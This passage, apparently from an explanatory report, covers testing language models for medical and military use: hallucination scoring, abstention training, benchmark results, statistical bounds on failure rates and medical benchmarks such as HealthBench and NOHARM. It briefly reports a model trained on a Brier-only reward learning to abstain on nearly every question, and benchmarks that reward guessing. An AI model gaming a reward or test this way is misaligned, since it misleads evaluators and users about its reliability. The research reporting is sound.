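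The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the cases, old and new, carries no information. This assumption fails if a hospital sets its cut-off using adult patients and then opens a children's ward, or if a new virus appears. An army that sets its cut-off using reports from one theatre of war can't rely on the guarantee in another, where the terrain, equipment and enemy differ. Even within one theatre, the enemy may change tactics to avoid recognition. The software will still label its lists 90%, so users can't detect the problem from the output.

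Free text causes another difficulty because a model can rank a fixed list of diagnoses, but nobody can list every possible military plan. Software can build a list from sampled answers, but this list will omit any right answer the model never produced.

### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that models guess partly because tests reward it. They asked an open DeepSeek model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

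Kalai and colleagues trace these errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to reproduce the patterns in its text. No pattern connects a name to a birthday, so the model can only learn each date separately. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the error rate on such facts is at least roughly the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The same reasoning probably applies to a rare side effect described in a single case report. Kalai and colleagues don't regard these errors as inevitable, because later training can teach a model to answer "I don't know".

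Most tests discourage models from answering "I don't know". If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a model with a probability q of being right scores an average of q points by guessing and 0 by abstaining, so it should guess even when q is tiny. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers who train models to do well on such tests may therefore be training them to guess.

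The remedy is to penalise wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a chosen confidence threshold. The expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

The expected score from answering is positive only when the model's confidence, q, is greater than the threshold, t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. At a threshold of 90%, answering has an expected score of plus half a point if the model's confidence is 95%, and minus 1 point if it is 80%.

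Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions. Otherwise a cautious model and a bold one can each be best under a different unstated penalty. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version published in *Nature* in May, calls tests with stated penalties "open rubric" evaluations. Kalai and colleagues argue there that separate hallucination tests won't be enough, because such tests rarely appear on the leaderboards that developers compete on.

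### Training models to abstain or to report their confidence

Developers can include the same penalty in the training reward. With a fixed penalty, the model learns one threshold, which may suit a quiz but not a dosing tool. It is more flexible to put the threshold in the prompt and train one model to follow it. An earlier attempt at this failed, because the model made about as many errors whatever threshold the prompt gave.

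*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the training algorithm. The algorithm has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the average reward from each reward, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the rewards. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, this gives +1 and −1 whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. The division therefore removes the information that the penalty has increased. The paper's method omits the division and scales down the rewards at high thresholds so that very large penalties do not dominate the training.

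Researchers tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, on eight benchmarks of maths, science and factual knowledge. When they raised the threshold in the prompt from 10% to 90%, the share of questions on which the model abstained rose from 19% to about 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% set in the prompt.

These averages imply that wrong answers fell from roughly 26% of all questions to 10%, while right answers fell from 55% to 41%. The method therefore lost nearly as many right answers as it avoided wrong ones. It largely preserved the model's general abilities, but none of the benchmarks involved real clinical or military work.

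Another approach trains the model to state its confidence and lets the user choose the threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages the penalty over all thresholds from 0 to 1. For a stated confidence p, the resulting reward is 2p − p² if the answer is right and −p² if it is wrong. If the model is right with probability q, its expected reward is 2pq − p², which is highest when the stated confidence p equals q. That maximum is q², so becoming more accurate also increases the expected reward.

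Training for calibration must also reward correct answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a reward based only on the Brier score. A model can maximise this reward by giving worthless answers with zero confidence. A small Qwen model trained this way abstained on about 94% of questions. In one test it answered 0.55% of questions correctly, yet its ECE was 0.009 and its AUROC was 0.96. Other versions of the reward gave 63% to 68% accuracy on that test, with an ECE of 0.07 to 0.12. A developer who reports excellent calibration should therefore also report accuracy and the share of questions answered.

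### How often leading models guess

The testing company Artificial Analysis measures guessing with AA-Omniscience, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced. The original version has 6,000 difficult factual questions in six fields, including health. Models can't search the web and are told to answer only if confident. Another language model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted.

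The "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully right: wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted). A rate of 59% therefore means that the model gave a wrong answer in 59% of the cases where it failed to give a fully right one, rather than in 59% of all cases.

Artificial Analysis reported widely varying rates in autumn 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reported 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' page for the current version of the test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 as the most accurate model.

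| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as share of all questions | Wrong, as share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 5% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | 17% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |

The last two columns and the figures marked "about" are calculated from the published scores and ignore partly right answers. Claude Fable 5.2 guesses more readily than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it gets more questions right. The last column is probably the most useful for a user who acts on every answer.

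Companies also use the term "hallucination rate" differently. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later that day. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for the same model that month. These figures could all be correct if the tests and definitions differ. For example, a model that gets 96% of questions right and guesses wrongly on half of the rest has a rate of 2% across all questions, but 50% across the questions it didn't get right.

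Guessing has become less common since the previous generation of models, though not steadily. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* gave a guessing rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was also slightly more accurate. On the updated test, however, GPT-6.2 Astra had a higher guessing rate (59%) than GPT-6 Astra (50%).

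A model that guesses less may also give fewer right answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Argon had a hallucination rate of 15% on the earlier version of the test, and that its accuracy was 50%, 13 points below GPT-6 Astra's. Part of that gap may come from questions Argon declined to answer but would have got right, and part may come from Argon knowing less. Caution doesn't have to mean low accuracy, since Gemini 4 Carbon rarely guesses on the updated test yet is 10 points more accurate than Argon.

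Which of the two models is better depends on how serious an error is. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Argon scored 42 and GPT-6 Astra 43. GPT-6 Astra would lead by 13 points if there were no penalty, while Argon would lead by more than 20 if the penalty were 3 points, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%.

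A penalty alone also can't show whether a cautious model is useful. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in their original test.

### When declining to answer does harm

The formula for the penalty treats "I don't know" as harmless, which is often untrue in medicine and defence. For example, a patient with chest pain who gets no advice may wait until morning to seek care, and a commander who gets no assessment of a possible attack still has to decide whether to move.

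Suppose a model scores 1 point for a right answer, loses w points for a wrong one and loses h points for not answering. If its answer has probability q of being right, it should answer when q − (1 − q)w > −h, which simplifies to q > (w − h)/(1 + w). If a wrong answer loses it 9 points and not answering loses it none, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. If not answering loses it 4 points instead, the threshold falls to 50%. If not answering is as harmful as a wrong answer, the model should always answer.

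One threshold therefore won't suit every question a hospital's system receives. A question about a child's breathing is too urgent to wait for a nurse, unlike one about a routine vaccination. For this reason, NOHARM, the test of medical advice in which most severe errors were omissions, includes a comparison with doing nothing.

Passing a case to a person also takes time. If a clinician needs five minutes for each of the 300 least confident answers, the review takes 25 hours, and an urgent case may be at the back of the queue. The system therefore needs a safe default until someone reviews each case. For chest pain, that means telling the patient to call an ambulance rather than wait for a reply.

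## How much testing is needed before a reliability claim is justified?

To show that a model fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases, testers must run about 3,000 different cases without a failure. Showing a failure rate ten times lower requires ten times as many cases, so testing alone can't establish extremely low failure rates. The cases must also resemble the ones the model will meet in use, and repeating the same cases adds little evidence.

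### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of cases and testers try it on n independent ones. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, because a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a result. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts that Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who discussed this "rule of three" in 1983, stressed that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero.

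*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the rule to safety tests of language models. The third column below uses the size of AdvBench, a common test set of 520 harmful requests.

| True failure rate | Clean trials needed to show a lower rate | Chance of no failures in 520 trials | Chance of no failures in 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
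| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59.4% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 94.9% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 99.5% | 90.5% |

Finding no failures in 520 requests is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. Kaur concludes that current test sets are large enough to detect common failures but far too small to detect rare, catastrophic ones.

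One failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Testers who allow for one failure therefore need about 4,700 trials to support a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000. They should choose the number of trials in advance, because extending a test until the result looks good weakens the guarantee. If they change the model to fix a failure, the count restarts because the earlier trials tested a different model.

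Comparing two models' failure rates takes more test cases than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

### Can testing show that failures are extremely rare?

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before language models. A common requirement for critical systems in civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with that failure rate still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

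In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software runs for an average of 10 billion hours before it fails, so testers with one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years.

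Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rest take ever longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

They also calculated that, for someone whose only evidence about a system is that it has run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). After one month without failure, the chance of a second is therefore only 50%.

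Evidence other than testing also has limits. If a development method has produced a good system eight times out of eight, the same kind of reasoning gives a 10% chance of failure the ninth time, far above one in a billion. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence strengthened the case, but not by enough. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but acknowledges the same difficulty at very high reliability.

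One reply is that testing has become much faster. Butler and Finelli themselves allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in service but can process them quickly in a test. A system that receives one input a month in service, tested at ten inputs a second, would need 16 days of testing. Language models partly fit this exception, since a hospital that writes 100 summaries a day could have a model write 300,000 from old records fairly quickly.

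Somebody still has to mark the answers, and at five minutes each, a clinician needs 250 hours for 3,000 summaries and 25,000 hours, or about 15 working years, for 300,000. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but noted that the main doubt then becomes whether the test set-up and the marking are correct. They also denied ever setting a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

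A second reply is to combine tests with earlier evidence, using a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose earlier evidence makes a hospital 90% sure that a tool's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. The method assumes the worst case that fits this belief, with a 90% chance that the rate is exactly 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is just over 1 in 1,000. After 1,000 clean trials, the hospital can be 96% sure that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000:

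0.9 × 0.99999^1000 / (0.9 × 0.99999^1000 + 0.1 × 0.999^1000) ≈ 0.96.

Justifying the initial 90% is the hard part, because a belief this strong would be difficult to defend for a language model on its own. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a study of self-driving cars, suggests adding safety subsystems that don't use machine learning, since engineers can verify these by conventional methods. In a prescribing tool, a fixed dose limit could be such a subsystem.

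In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) extended the method to tests that may not be independent. They found that an assessor needs a minimum level of confidence before testing starts. Below that level, a long run of successes eventually makes the assessor less sure that the system is reliable enough. In some scenarios, a few failures justified more confidence than no failures, perhaps because a system can also pass every test when the tests are all alike.

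Safeguards can lower the bound too, though by less than people often assume. Suppose a hospital misses a penicillin allergy only when both a language model and a separate search program overlook it. Each has found the allergy in all of its own 3,000 test records. Multiplying the two bounds gives one miss in a million, but this assumes the two fail independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes a 2020 result that doesn't need this assumption. If both overlook the allergy in a share p of records, each must overlook it in at least that share, so the chance of passing all 6,000 tests is at most (1 − p)^6000. This gives a bound of 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000.

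*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which operators limit early use and expand it as the record of safe operation grows. A hospital could begin with one ward where nurses check every summary the model writes, so that a failure does little harm while there is still little evidence of reliability.

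### Repeated runs are not new cases

Suppose a hospital runs each of 100 test cases ten times and finds no failures in the 1,000 answers. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate only if the answers were independent. A model that handles a case correctly once will probably do so again, so the other nine runs provide little evidence about how it would handle a different patient.

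Statisticians measure this with the within-case correlation, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between cases. For the steady Model A described earlier, which always fails on the same ten questions, ρ is 1. For the erratic Model B, which has the same chance of failing on any question, ρ is 0. With m runs per case, the effective sample size is

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

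If ρ is 0.8, the 1,000 answers are equivalent to about 122 independent ones (1,000/8.2). More runs per case barely help, because the effective size of 100 cases cannot exceed 100/0.8 = 125. The bound on the failure rate is roughly 2.5% rather than 0.3%. The hospital would have to take ρ from an earlier test, because a test without failures has no variation from which to estimate it. Kaur also warns that the formula is only an approximation when used this way. A safer method is to count each case once, as a success if all ten runs are right. With no failures in 100 cases, this gives a bound of 3% on the share of cases in which the model fails at least once in ten runs.

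Repeated runs of a model on the same problem are often highly correlated. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. The within-problem correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the margin of error by at most 23%. With the margins calculated correctly, the data could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in the ranking. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by one model gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

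Repeated runs are still needed to measure consistency, and they make a score more precise if the claim covers only the cases tested. Zhou and colleagues suggest running each problem two or three times as a pilot, then spending the rest of the budget on new problems.

New cases can also overlap. If testers write 25 variants of each patient's story and results within a story have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is 29% of the number of variants tested. Attack tests need particular care because an expert may adapt each prompt to the model's previous reply. If an expert sends 100 prompts this way, Kaur counts them as one trial.

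Published results often leave out what readers need to make these corrections. Kaur gives the example of Claude 2, an early model that Anthropic reported had produced a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out the rate per response. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) adds that a reported failure rate of 0% may not mean zero failures if the developer gives neither the number of trials nor the rounding rule.

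### Errors over many steps

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 50-step task without error 60.5% of the time (0.99^50), if its errors are independent. To complete 99% of such tasks, it could make only about one error in 5,000 steps, and showing that error rate would take about 15,000 independent steps without an error.

However, errors in the steps of a task are usually related. If 1% of steps go wrong on average, the share of tasks completed without error can range from 50%, if no task contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of tasks. The figure of 60.5% is one possibility in this range.

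The result can also be worse than 50%, because testers often measure each step with correct inputs. In real use, an agent that opens the wrong patient's record will probably get most of the later steps wrong too. But a later step may catch an earlier mistake, for example when a pharmacy system rejects an impossible dose. Testing whole tasks avoids guessing how these effects combine. Pan and colleagues recommend testing agents this way, with ambiguous instructions and tools that partly fail included in the tests.

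### Analysing failures before testing

Nobody can test every case, so engineers first work out which failures to look for. In failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways a system can fail, with the causes, effects, warning signs and controls for each. Pan and colleagues adapt this to AI by looking for failures at four levels: technical components, the agent's working loop, its conduct (such as exceeding its authority), and the network of agents and people around it.

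Suppose a field hospital uses a model to summarise a wounded soldier's notes for the surgical team. A short analysis might look like this.

| Failure | Possible cause | Possible harm | Detection | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tourniquet time | Unclear handwriting, or two times in the notes | Surgeons misjudge how long the limb has lacked blood | Compare the time with the medic's record | Copy the time directly and show its source |
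| Morphine dose missing | Medic recorded it on a separate card | Second dose causes an overdose | Match the summary against the drug log | Hold the summary until a person resolves the mismatch |
| Penicillin allergy missing | Software did not retrieve that page | Severe allergic reaction | Search all pages separately for allergies | Write "not found" instead of "none" |
| Two soldiers' notes mixed | Similar names, or text left from the previous case | Treatment for the wrong person | Compare identity numbers on every page | Reject any file with two numbers |
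| No summary | Network failure | Surgery starts without key facts | Alarm after a set time | Send the original notes with the soldier |

The first three failures arise in technical components, and mixed notes can also come from the working loop if the agent reuses its memory. Failures of conduct would matter more if the agent could order blood or drugs.

Each row needs its own test. Showing that the tourniquet time is wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases takes about 3,000 records of soldiers with a tourniquet, all with the correct time. If only one casualty in ten has a tourniquet, testers who pick records at random will need about 30,000. Selecting only records of soldiers with a tourniquet reduces the work by nine tenths.

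### Accelerated testing, failure reports and the reliability case

Selecting records in this way is a mild form of accelerated testing, which concentrates on conditions where failures are likely or severe. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) describes three ways to do this with AI. Testers can run the system more often than users would, give it difficult or corrupted inputs, or change its operating environment. For casualty notes, they might smudge the handwriting, remove pages or cut the network connection.

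To estimate failure rates in service from stress tests, testers need to know how common each tested condition is in practice. If the model fails on 10% of smudged notes and 2% of real notes are smudged, smudging accounts for failures in only 0.2% of cases. A military hospital may not know before a war how common each condition will be.

Pan and colleagues recommend a system for reporting failures after deployment, analysing their causes and checking whether each correction worked. Its records must include how much people used the tool. Their example is self-driving cars in California, where companies reported how often a car left autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo had 224 such events and Zoox had 58, but Zoox's rate per 1,000 miles was about seven times as high (0.593, compared with 0.083 for Waymo). Similarly, a hospital that counts only incident reports can't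 tell whether a fall in reports means that the tool is becoming safer or that staff are using it less.

Such records are also limited by which events they count. A car can leave autonomous mode without crashing, and it may do something dangerous without anyone taking over. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* warns against judging safety from exits from autonomous mode or their trend. Counting the summaries that doctors correct has the same weakness, because it leaves out the errors they overlook.

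The results go into a reliability case, a written argument that the system is fit for a particular use. It includes the failure definition, operational envelope and evidence that every reliability claim needs, along with the system's intended function, a monitoring plan and the limits of the evidence. It also lists the changes, such as a new model or document collection, after which the old evidence no longer applies, at least to the parts of the system they affect.

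Frequent updates can make a strong claim impossible. If a vendor changes its model every month and a clinic can mark only 250 cases a month, the clinic's own tests can never bound the failure rate below 1.2%. Newer Bayesian methods can carry over some evidence from the old version, but they rely on assumptions, such as that the update did not make the system worse, which is often doubtful for language models.

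Pan and colleagues base their programme on long experience with other technology, not on a trial showing that it reduces failures in language models. They acknowledge that no field records are yet good enough to measure the programme's effect.

### What else weakens test evidence

Even a large test can mislead if the model saw the questions during training, because it may repeat memorised answers that it couldn't work out for a new patient. Keeping the questions secret reduces this risk. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published plans for a programme that tests volunteers' models on data the developers can't see.

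Marking errors limit what a test can prove. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model will appear to fail 2% of the time. A marker who overlooks failures is more dangerous. If the marker catches 80% of them, 3,000 apparently clean cases support an upper bound of only 1 in 800 on the failure rate, because 3/(3,000 × 0.8) = 0.00125. The same correction applies when the marker is a model.

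The rule of three covers only cases like those in the test. If children make up 5% of a clinic's patients but none of the test cases, a model could get a perfect result and still fail on every child. Kaur compared two sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. Requests within the test sets scored 0.18 for similarity of wording with each other, but only 0.057 with the real queries. The sets therefore don't represent ordinary use, though they may still resemble real attacks. In war, an enemy who learns which inputs cause failures can supply them on purpose.

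An average error rate also does not show how severe the errors are. If a model makes 30 errors in 3,000 summaries and only one is grave, its overall error rate is 1%, while the 95% upper bound on its rate of grave errors is about 1 in 630. A reliability claim should give a separate bound for each level of severity.

### NIST's draft evaluation method

In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for designing tests of AI systems, by Phillips and colleagues. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) takes its name from "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The period for public comments ended on 6 October. The method has four stages, which Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists:

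1. **Articulate and organise.** The organisation states what it wants to learn about the system.
2. **Define and construct.** It decides what to measure and designs the tests.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs them.
4. **Synthesise and interrogate.** It works out what the results mean for its decision.

The draft calls the parts of a test "Events" and "Tools". They produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. For the casualty summaries, one concept could be the omission of critical facts, which testers could study with old records and in a field exercise with medics.

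The draft recommends several complementary methods, including tests in real conditions, rather than a standard list of tests that every system must pass. It also warns that a measure can stop being useful once people make it a target. For example, a vendor could tune a model to score well on a medical exam without improving its summaries. NIST covers automated benchmarks in a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

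The TEVV-Athlon mainly adds to the statistics a procedure for choosing what to measure. The field hospital can use the rule of three to work out that it needs 3,000 clean cases, but not to decide whether to count missing allergies or misspelt names. But the draft is flexible enough that two hospitals can both follow it and produce results that nobody can compare. A vendor could also choose objectives that its product already meets. Marks therefore advises buyers to ask why the testers chose their measurements and what they did not test.

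## What have tests of medical language models found?

Leading models now answer almost every medical exam question correctly, but they still make serious mistakes on realistic cases. When researchers gave 24 AI systems the kind of questions doctors send to specialists, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, mostly because it left out something important. On NHS patient records, a model flagged every patient who had a medication problem, but its full review was correct for fewer than half of all patients.

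### From exam questions to realistic cases

In September 2026, a model called Darwin became the first to score 100% on MedQA's medical licensing questions, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Once several models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show which is better or whether the next version is safer.

Exam questions are also easier than medical practice, because they supply the facts needed and always list the right answer among the options. Bedi and colleagues (2025) tested models on exam questions in which they had replaced the right answer with "none of the other answers", which then became the correct choice.

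Suppose a question describes a heart attack and offers heart attack, pneumonia, acid reflux and panic attack as options. If "heart attack" is replaced with "none of the other answers", a model that has worked out the diagnosis will choose the new option, but a model that looks for the listed condition that best fits the description may choose acid reflux.

Leading models did much worse on the changed questions. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) cites one example in which accuracy fell from 85% to 60%. So at least 25 of every 100 answers depended on seeing the right option. This suggests that the models were partly matching familiar patterns instead of reasoning from the patient's symptoms.

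The test doesn't show that the models can't reason at all, since 60% is still far better than guessing. A model may also have learned to avoid "None of the other answers" because it is rarely correct in ordinary exams. Newer models have since replaced these ones and may do better.

Few studies test medical language models on more than exams and invented cases. Normand and colleagues cite a review which found that only 5% of studies of these models used real patient data.

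### HealthBench and the worst of several answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests models on conversations instead of multiple-choice questions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped write its 5,000 realistic conversations, which span 49 languages. For each conversation, doctors wrote a rubric, a list of criteria for what a reply should or should not do. TechRound reports 48,562 criteria in total, each worth up to 10 points or carrying a penalty.

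Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, which documents a public version of the test, gives the example of a woman with diabetes who is afraid of needles and worried about low blood sugar, and who asks what she should know before starting insulin.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Explains why she may need insulin | 5 |
| Explains how to monitor for safety | 7 |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 |
| Tells her to consult her doctor about the dose | 4 |
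| Invents clinical information | −8 |
| Gives an overly complex explanation | −2 |

A second model checks which criteria the reply meets. The score is the points earned divided by the 22 positive points available. A reply that meets the first four criteria and avoids the last two scores 1. A reply that leaves out only safety monitoring scores 15/22, or 0.68, and one that covers everything but invents a clinical fact scores 14/22, or 0.64. A score of about two thirds can therefore mean that a reply is incomplete or that part of it is false.

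HealthBench also measures reliability with **worst-at-k**, the lowest score a model gets when it answers the same question k times. Suppose four answers to one question score 0.8, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.3. They average 0.63, but worst-at-4 is 0.3. Worst-at-2 is the average of the lower score over all six possible pairs, which is 0.5. If every answer scored either 0 or 1, worst-at-k would be the same as all-of-k success.

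When models answered each question 16 times, the worst score was up to a third below the average, according to TechRound. Some of this gap may come from marking errors, because wrongly failing one good answer in 16 lowers the worst score. The worst score also falls as the number of answers per question rises, so comparisons between models need to use the same number.

Scores also depend on which model grades the answers. OpenAI used GPT-4.1, which agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other. Inspect Evals reran parts of the test on samples of 250 conversations, with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.505, compared with 0.60 in the original study. On a subset using only criteria that several doctors had agreed on, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate was 19%, compared with 8% in the original. The sample and model version also differed, so the grader may not explain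 all of the difference. Buyers should still be wary of comparing scores from different test set-ups.

Doctors who wrote replies without AI scored 0.13. Those who could edit replies from September 2024 models scored 0.31. With April 2025 models they scored 0.48, about the same as those models alone (0.49). OpenAI cautions that doctors don't normally answer patients in long chat messages. The 0.13 score mostly reflects how few of the rubric's points the doctors' written replies covered, and is weak evidence of how well they would treat patients.

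### HealthBench Professional

In 2026 OpenAI released a harder test of models on clinicians' work, covering consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the examples came from doctors who were trying to expose weaknesses in the models. The test also includes 3.5 times as many of the hardest conversations as a random selection would.

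Doctors with unlimited time and internet access, but no AI, scored 43.7. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version of ChatGPT with medical search and other clinical tools. The same model can therefore perform differently in two products, but it is unclear how much of the gain came from the clinical tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports newer scores. They are adjusted for reply length, so a model can't score higher just by writing more.

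| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.1% |
| Doctors without AI (earlier release) | 43.7% |

A score of 63.4% is the average share of rubric points earned on a deliberately difficult set of conversations, not the share of answers that were right. For the same reason, the doctors' score does not mean that they are wrong more than half the time.

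OpenAI designed the test, ran its competitors' models and used its own GPT-5.4 to grade the Claude models' answers. When Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer, OpenAI substituted an answer from Claude Opus 5, which may have lowered the score. Each figure is the best result at any level of reasoning effort. The test data are public, so other groups can check the ranking. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

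### NOHARM: what would happen if a doctor followed the advice?

A rubric score doesn't show whether a lost point would have hurt anyone. NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) estimates the harm that could follow if a doctor did everything the model recommended and nothing else. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) bases the test on electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary-care doctor writes to a specialist for advice about a patient.

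1. The researchers chose 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, and changed details so that nobody could identify the patients.
2. Eight language models suggested good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 4,249 actions.
3. Three doctors rated each action from 1 to 9, which gave 12,747 ratings. A rating of 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a rating of 1 means that carrying it out could.
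4. Software compares a model's advice with the list. Leaving out an action rated 7 or higher is an error of omission. Recommending one rated 3 or lower is an error of commission.

An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe. The three scores were within two points of each other in 95.5% of the ratings for clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions.

One case concerns a 68-year-old woman with advanced skin cancer who had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug. Her doctor asked whether she could continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro called another attempt reasonable and recommended first giving her other drugs to prevent a reaction, then infusing the nivolumab more slowly.

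#### Harm rates and omissions

The main comparison covered 20 general or medical language models and four clinical tools that use retrieval-augmented generation. Each system made severe errors in between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than inaction. This is a low standard, because a doctor without AI would rarely do nothing.

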